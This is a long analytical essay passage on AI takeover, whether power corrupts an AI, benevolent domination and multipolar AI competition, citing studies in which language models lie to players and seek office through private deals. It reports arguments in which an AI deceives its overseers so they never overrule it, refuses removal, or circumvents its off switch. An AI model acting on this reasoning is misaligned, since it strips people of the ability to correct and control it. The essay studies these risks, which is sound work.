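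The United States also never had a decisive strategic advantage. Russia, China and several other nuclear-armed states could deter it, and smaller states could hope to get nuclear weapons too. Monteiro says his theory would no longer apply if one state could control how all the others behaved abroad. His theory is therefore a better guide to an AI that is well ahead but still vulnerable than to one that nobody could stop. The American government invaded Iraq partly because it wrongly believed that Iraq had an active weapons programme. An AI that could inspect every laboratory in the world would not make that mistake, and it could shut down a real programme without a war.

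## Does power change the one who holds it?

An AI that took control only to be safe might later use it for much more than safety. People often expect this of human rulers. The English historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." People quote him to support three separate claims: that bad people are more likely to seek and win power, that the struggle for power makes people worse, and that holding power makes them worse.

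Bad character could help an AI win power, as it may help a person. A race among developers may favour acquisitive AIs, and an AI that has seized control has shown it was willing to. Competing for power could also make an AI worse, because developers who fall behind may retrain it to be more ruthless. But a lone AI might never have been in a race, and people might have given it control voluntarily. Holding power could corrupt even that AI, if being in charge changed its goals.

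Power corrupts an AI only if the AI had better goals before it gained power. Bad behaviour in power does not prove that its goals changed. A shop assistant who has always wanted to steal may do so for the first time on the day the cameras fail. Similarly, Thompson's zinc buyer would seem to have been corrupted once nobody could punish theft, although its goals had not changed.

### An adaptation that AIs would lack

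Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argued that humans evolved to be corrupted by power. He imagined a young man in an ancestral tribe who honestly believes that the chiefs are corrupt and that everyone would be better off if he replaced them. His honesty helps him, because people are bad at lying and others can tell that he means it. Once in charge, he finds that he enjoys power, and it seems only fair to him that he should have several wives and that his children should get more of the meat. He never planned this, but men who changed in the same way left more descendants, who inherited both the idealism and the later selfishness.

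If this is right, people's feeling that they ought to take over for the common good is a poor guide to whether they should. Yudkowsky wrote that humans run on "corrupted hardware", and he proposed a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when it really would be good for the tribe. He did not think a society of AIs with accurate judgement would need such a rule. He compared a Friendly AI, his term for one designed to have good goals, being corrupted by power to "it starting to bleed red blood". He argued that corruption by power depends on particular circuits in the human brain, which would not appear in an AI by themselves.

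Yudkowsky told a plausible story about evolution but offered little evidence for it. He expected some readers to dismiss it as a just-so story. He also acknowledged a more serious problem, which is that hunter-gatherer bands tend to stop any one man from rising far above the others, so our ancestors may rarely have had the kind of power the story requires.

Corruption might also come from ordinary learning. An official who bends a rule, benefits and goes unpunished learns that bending rules works, and may bend a bigger one next time. Developers train AIs partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. An AI that kept learning this way after people had lost the ability to punish it could become steadily more corrupt, even without evolution.

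Yudkowsky was also writing about an AI carefully designed to have good goals. A language model trained on human writing might learn the tendency to be corrupted by power, just as it might learn ambition.

Training might even produce corrupted hardware of a different kind. Suppose developers reward an AI for completing tasks, and it completes more of them when it has more access to other people's computers. It might come to overestimate how much good its control does. Such an AI would need the rule Yudkowsky recommended for humans, for much the same reason.

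### Does secure power purify?

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment on the LessWrong forum, thinks people have misunderstood why rulers go bad. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd (2026) blames fear and rivalry rather than power itself. The essay is about a human who has no rivals and commands an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI).

Herd concludes that secure power "probably purifies" the person who holds it. Herd believes that most people feel more goodwill than ill will toward others, and that their circumstances largely determine how they behave and, over time, what they are like. Most monarchs risked death or torture if they lost power, and their advisers had strong reasons to flatter them. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have nothing to fear, and could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing, get honest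 advice at any time, and spend centuries thinking about what to do.

Herd reads history in the same way. He argues that in the last period of Russian serfdom, nobles mistreated their serfs mainly for money and rarely out of sadism, and that some of the worst abuses happened when nobles faced financial ruin. He admits that he knows about this period only from asking AI models, so the example is weak evidence for his view. He attributes most deaths under dictatorships to ignorance and mismanagement. For example, the Soviet party chief in the Ryazan region assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production suffered for years.

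Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent if one powerful person gains control of a superintelligence and keeps it. He gives a 1 to 10 per cent chance that both the ruler and the outcome would be truly horrible. He calls his predictions very uncertain and would prefer to slow or pause AI development.

Another LessWrong user, cousin_it, takes the opposite side in a debate with Herd, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey …* (2026). He argues that people have usually suffered more when their rulers' power was more absolute and less accountable. King Leopold II treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, so his character cannot explain the difference. cousin_it also doubts that a ruler would accept honest advice. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, he writes, and a flattering AI would let them lose touch with reality.

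Leopold's case is useful because it compares one man with himself. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because he had both more power over the Congolese than over the Belgians and more to gain from abusing them. Herd attributes the abuse to the profits from rubber, which a ruler with a superintelligence would not need. cousin_it expects this reply and points to the Native Americans, whose land the early United States wanted but whose labour it did not need. A ruler who needs nothing from people may have no reason to exploit them, but also has little reason to spare them if they are in the way.

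Readers of the debate also argued that safety and comfort may not improve anyone. One imagined giving absolute power to a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for and never faces a difficulty unless they request one. There is little reason to expect that child to grow into a good ruler. Another pointed out that many people today are physically safe but still worry about what others think of them. Herd agreed that a ruler's wish for social standing could be a problem.

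No human has ever had the kind of security Herd describes, so neither side can test its view directly. His argument is also about people, and only some of it would apply to an AI that ruled alone.

| Herd's premise about a human ruler | Does it apply to an AI ruling by itself? |
|---|---|
| Most people feel more goodwill than ill will | Only if training has given the AI goodwill toward people |
| A ruler with nothing to fear has less reason to harm anyone | Yes, once nobody can threaten the AI |
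| Generosity costs almost nothing | Yes if the AI's wants are limited, but an AI that always wants more gives something up |
| An honest AI adviser points out mistakes | No, because the AI would have to find its own mistakes |
| The ruler's values improve over the centuries | Doubtful, because the AI may protect its present goals from change |

How a powerful AI would rule depends mostly on whether it has goodwill toward people. Herd expects long reflection to make a ruler's values more consistent, which he says is very good if those values are good on balance and very bad if they are not. An AI that was indifferent to people could think for a thousand years in perfect safety and remain indifferent. Security would remove one of its reasons to harm them without giving it any reason to help. We therefore can't infer how an AI would rule from Herd's estimate of 90 to 99 per cent.

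### Experiments with human leaders

It is hard to tell from real rulers whether power corrupts, because people who are already corrupt may be drawn to it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders and the rest to be followers. Nobody had sought or fought for the role, so any effect had to come from having more or less power.

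Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide real money with followers in the same room. By default the leader got 220 points and each follower 190. A selfish option gave the leader 50 more points and took 60 from the followers in total. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had a very selfish option, which gave them 150 more points and took 180 from the followers.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later used the same design at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019). The table shows the share of leaders in each experiment who chose a selfish or very selfish option.

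| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Having more followers and having more options each made leaders more selfish in the original experiment, but only having more options did so in the later one. Giurge and colleagues gave their leaders a test of moral reasoning before the decision, which may have made them think harder about fairness. Leaders with three followers scored lower on that test, even though they did not take more money.

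The effect of the extra option was also fragile. It lost statistical significance when Giurge and colleagues included leaders from sessions too small to keep everyone anonymous. They suggested leaders may have held back when their followers could work out who they were. If so, power made people more selfish mainly when nobody could hold them responsible, which is the situation a lone AI would be in.

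These results don't require any change in the leaders themselves. A leader might feel guilty about any selfish choice, with guilt as bad as losing 100 points. This leader would turn down an extra 50 points but accept an extra 150, so adding the fourth option changes the decision but not the leader's values. Having more followers can have a similar effect. The selfish option takes 60 points from a single follower but only 20 from each of three, and the smaller loss to each may be easier to excuse.

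Bendahan and colleagues came closer to testing for a change in a second experiment, in which 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. Before anyone became a leader, the researchers asked participants what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 per cent chose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. They then gave 72 of the leaders more followers after five rounds and a very selfish option after ten. Leaders who had scored higher on honesty took less at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

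The second experiment is good evidence that people who gain more power will break a rule they have just endorsed. The link with testosterone fits Yudkowsky's idea that the human response to power is partly biological, although the researchers measured the hormone without changing it. An AI has no hormones, but it could still behave like the guilty leader, whose conduct changed because a larger prize became available.

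### Language models in charge

If language models have learned to imitate human rulers, they may behave worse when researchers put them in charge. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested this with eleven models. In each game, four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each player earns a third of what it takes out and a quarter of what remains. The remainder then doubles, up to $120, but the game ends if it falls below $12.

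In one version, three "peasants" take up to $30 each, and a "king" can then take as much of the rest as it likes. For every $3 the king takes, it gains $1 but loses 75 cents from its share of the remainder. This leaves the king 25 cents better off, while the peasants lose $2.25 in total. Taking a lot can also destroy the pool, along with everything the king could have earned later.

Adding a king reduced the share of games that lasted all twelve rounds by 73 per cent on average, and by 87 per cent when the king could also tell the peasants how much money was in the pool. Kings gave a false figure in 108 of the 115 rounds Borah checked, usually understating the amount so that the peasants would leave more for the king.

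Some of this looks more like bad planning than corruption. With GPT-4o-mini as king, the group earned only $42, compared with $1,032 when all four players were equal. The king took almost everything right away, which was bad for the king as well. GPT-4o and o3 did much better. In their longest games, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share. GPT-4o often wrote that it was holding back for everyone's benefit, but a purely selfish king that planned ahead would also wait until the last round. A lone AI might show the same restraint only while it needed people.

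Borah also tested whether the models were just acting out stories about kings. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels such as "Agent D" made almost no difference to how GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved. For these two models, the rules of the game seem to matter more than the word "king". They could still have learned from human writing how to behave in a powerful position, whatever it is called.

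Other experiments give more mixed results. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents contribute to a common fund under a manager who could punish and reward the others. Grok 3 contributed in only 16 per cent of cases when there was no manager. But when Grok 3 was the manager, its groups earned nearly as much as those under Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best manager. Power did not make Grok worse here, perhaps because a manager also profits when the others contribute.

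When the manager was paid a salary, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began to offer private deals to win or keep the job, which they had never done when it was unpaid. Claude and Qwen, which had already made such deals, made more of them, while GPT-4o made none. This fits the claim that the struggle for power makes agents worse. Elections did little to restrain the managers, since groups whose members were all the same model kept the same manager in all 27 elections.

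In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had language models play government bodies under three invented constitutions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abused its office in 10 per cent of runs under a "communist" constitution, 60 per cent under a "federal" one, and none under a "socialist" one with shared authority and collective oversight. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 75, 42 and 30 per cent. Both models' rates were lowest with shared oversight, but Claude's was highest under the federal constitution and GPT-5 mini's under the communist one. Each figure rests on roughly ten runs, and another language model judged what counted as corruption. The constitutions also differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the amount of power.

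In games where models divide money with someone who has no say, they often split it fairly. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, found this across neutral versions of their instructions, but they also found that the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts, strongly affected behaviour. A model's fairness in such a game may therefore depend on how the researcher describes the task.

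All of these experiments use models weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and none gives a model power outside a game. They are also unsuited to fully testing Acton's claim, because a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed while it plays. The model can respond to having power during a game, but it starts the next one unchanged. To find out whether power changes an AI permanently, researchers would have to let it keep learning while it held power.

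### Mistakes that nobody can correct

A lone AI could rule badly even if power had no effect on its motives. Every ruler makes mistakes, and other people correct many of them by complaining, refusing to cooperate or replacing the ruler. If nobody can do these things, a mistake lasts until the ruler notices it.

Suppose a ruler makes one serious mistake every ten years, and other people get each one reversed after five years on average. An average of half a mistake will be in force at any time. Now suppose a second ruler is no more selfish and makes mistakes no more often, but nobody else can reverse them. If this ruler quickly notices and corrects half of its mistakes but never notices the rest, five will still be in force after a century, and 50 after a thousand years.

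In the debate with Herd, cousin_it gives India as an example of what accountability may achieve. Famines killed many millions there under British rule, and he says they stopped at independence. India has since had severe food shortages, but no famine on the colonial scale. Governments that needed the votes of hungry people had a strong reason to prevent famine, though independence also changed much else.

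Power may also make rulers worse at noticing their own mistakes. Bendahan and colleagues cite studies in which people with power ignored advice, became overconfident and had more trouble seeing another person's point of view. Many experiments of this kind only asked people to imagine or remember having power, so participants may have guessed how the researchers expected them to behave.

A superintelligence would be much better informed than Khrushchev was, because it could count the cattle in Ryazan itself instead of relying on frightened officials. Better information corrects mistaken beliefs, but it may not correct a mistaken goal. The AI that runs the power grid could measure every blackout perfectly and still never discover that it should care about more than blackouts, because it would judge each result by the same faulty measure. People could tell it, but it would have no reason to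 listen unless it already cared what they thought.

One danger Herd lists of giving a human ruler an obedient superintelligence is that even a basically good person might make a huge moral mistake, such as ignoring the interests of AIs that can feel, and never correct it. An AI with good intentions could do the same. If it understood that its goals might contain a mistake it could not see, it would have a reason to leave people able to overrule it, even if it did not doubt its motives.

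## Can a benevolent AI still dominate?

Imagine a lone AI that cares about people and gives them almost everything they ask for. It cures their diseases, builds their houses and carries out the laws they vote for. It turns down about one request in a thousand because it expects serious harm from granting it. It also won't let anyone overrule or remove it, because it thinks people would be worse off without it.

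This AI is peaceable in most of what it does, since people usually decide their own affairs. But it also dominates them, because they cannot refuse or undo the decisions it reserves for itself. One of these is whether to keep the AI at all, which matters far more than most of the requests it grants.

A different AI might have the same power but obey every request, even one to step down. It would have unchecked power without ruling anyone. Pettit counts even unused power of this kind as domination. He and other "republican" philosophers (the term is unrelated to the American party) hold that being free means having no master.

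### The kind master

The standard republican example is a slave whose master is kind and mostly leaves him alone. If freedom means only that nobody interferes with you, this slave is fairly free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that, oddly, on this view a slave would become freer as he got better at reading his master's moods and staying on his good side. Republicans reply that the slave's life has improved but his freedom hasn't. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, still holds that slaves lacked freedom however much latitude their masters gave them, because nothing in law protected their choices.

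Republicans apply the same reasoning to whole countries. They think independence makes a colony's people freer, even if the empire hardly governed them and their own government passes many more laws. In 1769 the English writer Joseph Priestley described the lightly governed American colonists as living in servitude, because a power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last.

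Republicans don't object to all interference. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob interferes when he withholds the keys, but he is following her instructions and answers to her, so he does not dominate her. An AI that enforced speed limits would likewise not dominate people if they had voted for the limits and could repeal them.

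### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that people might one day survive only if computers allowed it. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he said. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even this outcome would be a disaster. A superintelligence would be people's master however friendly it was, because it could interfere in their choices whenever it liked and they could not stop it.

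Sparrow argues that even a friendly AI that asked people what they wanted and did only that would dominate them, because power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify its actions in terms that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop it if they are not convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could give excellent justifications, but nobody could overthrow it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adds that the usual republican remedies, such as rewriting an agency's mandate or replacing its officials, would not help, because an AI's power over people would come from the gap in ability between it and them.

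Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. He expects people living under a superintelligence to fail it and to pander to the AI, as dogs and cats please their owners. Pandering would make the AI's good conduct harder to judge. An AI might grant 999 requests in 1,000 because it respects people's choices, or because people have stopped asking for anything it might dislike.

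### Power that its holder never uses

Critics think Pettit's definition covers too much. A very strong man could beat up his neighbours, and a persuasive one could talk them out of their savings, but it seems strange to say that either dominates them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Marilyn Friedman to count only actual or attempted interference as domination. It also discusses Ian Shapiro's example of a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but picks only on black children. He doesn't seem to dominate the white children as much, so his character appears to matter as well as his strength.

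A strong man is a poor comparison for an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, because if he attacked someone, the neighbours could join forces against him and the police could arrest him. A closer comparison is a racist bully who leaves white children alone only because he doesn't want to hurt them.

An AI's character might be much more reliable than a bully's. If it has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying kind each year, it has about a 90 per cent chance of staying kind for a century and a 37 per cent chance for a thousand years. An AI that could preserve its goals perfectly would do better, and might be less likely to mistreat people than any human government. If freedom is just a low risk of interference, people under such an AI could be very free. Republican theorists disagree, because they want to reduce the master's power rather than improve his character. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination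 and Freedom*, takes the middle position that a kind master may leave the slave with plenty of freedom, but that this freedom is worth less.

Sparrow admits that an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people pushes republican ideas to their limits, but argues that we would still be subject to its will, because if it wanted to "eat" us, it could. He thinks it would leave people free only if it were unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. Pettit similarly thinks that self-restraint by the powerful does not reduce domination, but that an inner block could, if it disabled them as a deep-seated neurosis does. An aversion that developers had trained into an AI might be such a block or just a strong preference, and the AI's behaviour might look the same either way.

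Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a block into a superintelligence, or that an AI with one would be a genuine agent. The doubt about agency is weaker. Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God* that most people can't form a real desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

Luck's main objection is that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. A perfectly good God could interfere in people's lives at will, and nobody could overthrow him. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should want God not to exist, even if God never interfered. A determined republican could accept this conclusion, but Luck expects it to surprise many republicans.

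Luck then argues that domination can be worth having. In Luck's example, humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI that can act against people's interests prevents the attack, while one that cannot lets it go ahead. The first outcome is clearly better, so Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with an AI stepping in for the right reasons.

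This is a good argument that freedom is not all that matters, and Sparrow himself accepts that people might sometimes have reason to become an AI's pets. But it doesn't show that people would be free under such an AI, and Luck doesn't claim they would. People would also have no way to stop the AI if its reasons were wrong.

### Hume's weaker creatures

In *Of Justice* (1751), David Hume imagined a species living among us that could reason but was too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought common humanity would require us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but we would owe them no justice. They could not really own anything, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted.

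Hume reached this conclusion because he thought justice exists only where it is useful. I leave your field alone partly because I want you to leave mine alone, and you could make trouble for me if I didn't. The strong have no such reason to follow rules when dealing with creatures who can never make trouble for them. Only their own "compassion and kindness" would restrain them.

Hume also thought that people would have no use for justice if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves. They would not need property rights or binding promises, because nobody would take advantage of anyone. So people would not need rules to protect them from a perfectly benevolent AI. They would need rules for any other powerful AI but could not enforce them, so either way, how they lived would depend on the AI's character.

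Hume's passage is controversial, as Zagorac notes in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*. Most of us think we owe justice to babies, who cannot retaliate either. But even if a powerful AI owed people justice, they could not force it to treat them justly. Hume could therefore be wrong about morality and still be right about how much the weaker side would depend on the stronger.

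As a real example, Hume wrote that Europeans felt so superior to American Indians that they threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The Indians were able to resist, but Europeans treated them as if they were not, and compassion did not protect them. Men in many countries denied women property, but Hume thought women were better placed than his imaginary creatures because they could usually win over some men and break up the alliance against them. People facing a lone AI would have no alliance to break up, unless its copies disagreed with each other.

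### Control for people's own good

An AI can take control because it cares about people. Suppose it wants everyone to live a long and healthy life. It takes over all driving, because human drivers kill people. It locks away alcohol and closes dangerous mountains to climbers. When voters elect a government whose health policy would cause thousands of deaths, it overrules them. It has no rivals to fear and wants nothing for itself, and each of these steps may save lives.

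Pettit, quoted by Luck, calls this kind of paternalism "an exemplar of domination" because the paternalist acts on their own view of your interests and treats yours as inferior. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good might sometimes benefit them. He objected to the further claim that, because they "truly" want it, they are not being coerced. An AI that could predict people's wishes better than they could might find this excuse especially convincing.

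*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) explains why an AI that values human welfare may not protect people's power to overrule it. Such an AI has good reason not to kill everyone, but it may have little reason not to deceive the few people who oversee it. Suppose it adds up the welfare of eight billion people, counting each person's welfare as 1, and 10,000 officials can overrule it. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the officials will make a mistake that lowers everyone's welfare by 1 per cent, the expected loss is 800,000. Deceiving the officials so that they never intervene would lower total welfare by at most 10,000, even if it ruined their lives, so the AI deceives them.

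The answer changes if the AI also values people having a say. If losing that say lowered everyone's welfare by just 0.1 per cent, the total loss would be 8 million, and the AI would leave the officials alone. It would also have a reason to leave them alone if it thought they might catch its mistakes.

Officials may stop overriding the AI because they have watched it closely and found that it acts well, which Clark calls trust. They may also stop because the AI controls what they see, which he calls capture. Outsiders might not notice the deception, since the override goes unused in both cases. Clark compares the result to the mild, protective government that Alexis de Tocqueville feared would keep citizens in "perpetual childhood".

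People could also hand over control themselves. Rost describes a legislature that sees an AI do one job well and gives it more, each time by a proper vote. In an emergency, the AI might go beyond its mandate and get approval afterwards. This is not domination as long as people can take the decisions back. But if an AI has run every hospital for 50 years, people may no longer know how to run one.

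### Can a ruler bind itself?

A benevolent AI that understood these dangers might want to limit its own power. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that a sovereign cannot do this by making laws, because he can repeal any law that troubles him and so was never bound by it. "He that can bind, can release," he wrote, and so no one can be bound to himself alone. An AI that wrote a rule into its own code but could still rewrite the code would be in the same position.

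Andrea could bind herself by giving Bob the keys to the cupboard, but only if the cupboard was too strong for her to break open. A lone AI could probably get around most constraints that people know how to build, even if it gave someone else control of them.

| What the AI does | Does this bind it? |
|---|---|
| Promises to obey people | No, because nobody can punish it for breaking the promise |
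| Writes a rule into its own code | Only if it can't rewrite the code or build a successor without the rule |
| Gives people an off switch | Only if it can't disable the switch or manipulate the people who hold it |
| Destroys the equipment that gives it its advantage | Yes, until it rebuilds the equipment |
| Creates other AIs as strong as itself | Perhaps, if they would act against it, but it is then no longer a lone AI |

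Rost finds it paradoxical for a superintelligence to accept limits that it could overcome. It might sincerely value accepting them, but then people would still depend on its character. Its design might make the limits impossible to get around, but nobody has shown how to design such limits for an AI this capable. It might also accept limits because it decides that it governs better when people trust it. That reason would be weaker if it could govern just as well without their trust, or could fake what they saw.

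Without an outside enforcer, an AI can bind itself only by making itself unable to do what it has ruled out. This would be easiest before it gained a decisive strategic advantage, while people could still inspect its design and enforce the limits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments. But a lone AI, unlike a country, would have no equals that could hold it to its commitments.

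The AI would also have to choose what to bind itself to. Sparrow warns that fixing its motives permanently would be risky, because its idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own. If it bound itself to step down whenever people asked, they could correct such a mistake, but Luck's corrupted humans could also remove it before attacking the aliens. It might ask for a delay, as Andrea did, so that a vote to remove it took effect only if people confirmed it a year later. That would give people time to reconsider, and give the AI time to argue its case or find a way around the switch.

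## How rivals restrain an AI and how they provoke it

Other AIs might hold an AI to limits it can't impose on itself. In a world with several AIs of comparable power, one that attacked people or broke an agreement could face retaliation from the others. But it would also have reason to fear those rivals and to try to become more powerful than they are.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), compares a future with a singleton ("monotheism") to one with many AIs of roughly equal power ("polytheism"). He thinks most writers on AI risk have assumed a singleton, and so have treated the goals of one AI as all that matters.

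### Coalitions

Suppose one AI has 3 units of military strength and four others have 2 each. The strongest can defeat any one of the others, but any two of them together have 4 units and can defeat it. If it expects them to join forces, it has good reason to leave them all alone.

Millidge illustrates this with strategy games such as *Civilization*. Against computer-controlled opponents, a player who gets ahead usually stays ahead, because more land supports more cities, science and soldiers, which win more land. Human opponents anticipate this and ally against the leader. The players usually end up in two alliances of almost equal strength, and Millidge expects a similar stalemate among AIs.

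In his description, however, the two alliances fight each other for the rest of the game. A coalition can therefore stop any one AI from ruling the world without making the AIs peaceable, and people could die in the fighting. Games may exaggerate the danger, as Millidge acknowledges, because one player can usually win only if others lose. Real AIs could agree to share resources.

A coalition also has to act in time. Each of the four weaker AIs would rather let the others do the fighting, and if they all wait, the leader may outgrow them. If the leader's strength doubles every year and theirs every two years, it will be stronger than all four combined in just under three years.

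### Guardian AIs

LeCun proposed a simple form of restraint by a rival, in which a second machine neutralises a dangerous one. In a half-joking passage that Muehlhauser quotes, LeCun said he expected the second machine to win because it could devote all its power to destroying the dangerous one, which would have to use some of its own to take over the world.

If a guardian AI and a dangerous AI each have 100 units of computing power, and the dangerous one uses 60 for its takeover, it has only 40 left to defend itself against the guardian's 100. But it could postpone the takeover and use all 100 units for defence. Even 40 units would be enough if one unit of defence could stop three units of attack.

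The guardian could also be dangerous itself. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Zador suggested building "protector robots", at least as well armed as other robots, solely to prevent robots from killing people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took Russell to be worried that such robots would have weapons and might have faulty goals. LeCun answered that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority over AI systems only. Developers would have to get that limit right, because it would be part of the robots' goals.

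LeCun also suggested using powerful AIs to set the goals of other powerful AIs. He compared this to a training method in which one program produces forgeries and another learns to detect them. Bengio replied that the detector tends to be biased, and that training a forger against a detector that never changes doesn't work. A guardian AI would similarly have to keep learning, or other AIs could learn to exploit its blind spots.

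In a 2024 interview with TIME, LeCun summed up his position as "my good AI against your bad AI". The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that nobody would have one if anyone could download a powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons although the police have a legal monopoly on force. That comparison supports his position only if good AIs stay stronger than bad ones, as American police are usually stronger than armed civilians. LeCun thinks they will, because he expects open research to keep well-meaning developers ahead.

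In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), the physicist and novelist David Brin argues that AIs should police each other. He says only one method has ever restrained powerful people: making them compete under fair rules, as lawyers do in court and companies do in markets. He proposes dividing AI into separate individuals of about equal strength and rewarding them with memory or processing power for exposing each other's misconduct. Brin thinks people will soon be too slow to catch a cheating AI, but that its equals could keep up however clever they all became.

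Brin would also require each advanced AI to keep an identifying "soul kernel" in a particular piece of hardware. Customers and other AIs could check for it and refuse to deal with an AI that had none. This would hurt an AI that needed to trade, but not one that could take what it wanted. An AI might make false accusations to collect a reward or weaken a competitor. Courts deal with dishonest lawyers through judges whose decisions the state enforces, but Brin leaves open what kind of court could try AIs.

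### One bad AI among ten

Having several AIs also gives developers more chances to learn. Millidge argues that the makers of a single AI without rivals have to get its goals right the first time, while a faulty AI among several may do limited harm and better ones can soon replace it. He thinks researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to make GPT-4 behave well if they had never seen a similar system. After several years of trial and error with earlier models, developers had methods that worked reasonably well.

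More AIs also mean more chances for something to go wrong, and how much this matters depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Suppose each AI has a 20 per cent chance of having dangerously faulty goals. The table compares a lone AI with ten AIs of equal strength.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A lone AI has faulty goals | 20% |
| Ten AIs, and one faulty AI is enough for a catastrophe | 89% |
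| Ten AIs, and a catastrophe requires more than half to be faulty | 0.6% |

If attack is much easier than defense, for example because one AI can release a virus that the other nine can't stop, a world with several AIs is far more dangerous than a world with one. It is far safer than a world with one if the healthy majority can contain the faulty AIs. Millidge compares this second case to human societies, which mostly work despite having many criminals and sociopaths.

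These figures assume that each AI's faults are independent of the others'. If all ten developers use the same training method and any flaw comes from that method, either all ten AIs are flawed or none are. The chance of catastrophe is then 20 per cent in every row, so having ten AIs offers no protection.

Easy defence also has a drawback, because a dangerous AI can defend itself too. Its rivals might keep it from spreading but be unable to remove it, much as a country can contain a hostile neighbour for decades without being able to overthrow its government.

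### Fear and haste

Rivals of equal strength can be dangerous even if none of them wants to rule. Sotala's two AIs each had reason to strike early in case the other did, and Powell's account of preventive war applies to conflict between two AIs as well as between people and an AI. Herd blamed the cruelty of human rulers on fear and rivalry, which are also present when there are several powerful AIs.

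Developers have a similar problem before their AIs exist. Suppose finishing first is worth 1 to a company, and it has a 30 per cent chance of doing so if it tests its AI thoroughly and a 60 per cent chance if it skips the tests. Skipping them raises the chance that its AI will be dangerous, and worth nothing to the company, from 5 to 20 per cent.

| What second place is worth | Test thoroughly | Skip the tests |
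|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the first AI takes over | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 80 per cent as much as first place | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The company skips the tests only if it expects the winner to take everything. Millidge makes the same point without numbers. A developer who is a few months late may lose some customers in a plural world but could lose everything in a race to build a singleton. So some of the carelessness that people blame on competition may come from the belief that one competitor will soon end the competition.

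Close races also make it harder for any AI to become a singleton, because the leader has less time to use its lead. According to Millidge, someone who expects a lone AI to be dangerous might therefore want laggards to race harder so that the leader can't get away, even though racing leaves less time for safety. Safeguards that stop a bad AI from taking over would also stop a good AI from disabling bad competitors.

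### Moloch

Competition might also weaken an AI's good values over time. *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes situations in which competitors keep giving up things they value to get ahead, until all of them are worse off. Alexander calls this kind of uncoordinated competition Moloch. In one of his examples, summarised in Zvi's *Moloch Hasn't Won*, fishermen fail to use filters that would benefit them all.

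Some invented numbers show how the trap works. Ten fish farms share a lake, and each would earn 100 if the water were clean. A filter costs 20, and every farm without one lowers the earnings of all ten by 6. If they all use filters, each earns 80. If one farm then removes its filter, it earns 94 and the others fall to 74. Whatever the others do, removing the filter saves a farm 20 and costs it only 6, so they all remove theirs and each earns 40.

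For AIs, consideration for people could be like the filter, because an AI that leaves land to farmers or waits for a parliament to approve its plans may grow more slowly than one that doesn't. Carlsmith's 2024 essay *When "yang" goes wrong* explains the general mechanism. The winner of a competition gets power, and power doesn't depend on goodness, so an agent that gives up some goodness for power is more likely to win. Hendrycks has a similar worry about selection among AIs. Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits and cooperation had limited such traps, and that technology would weaken all three.

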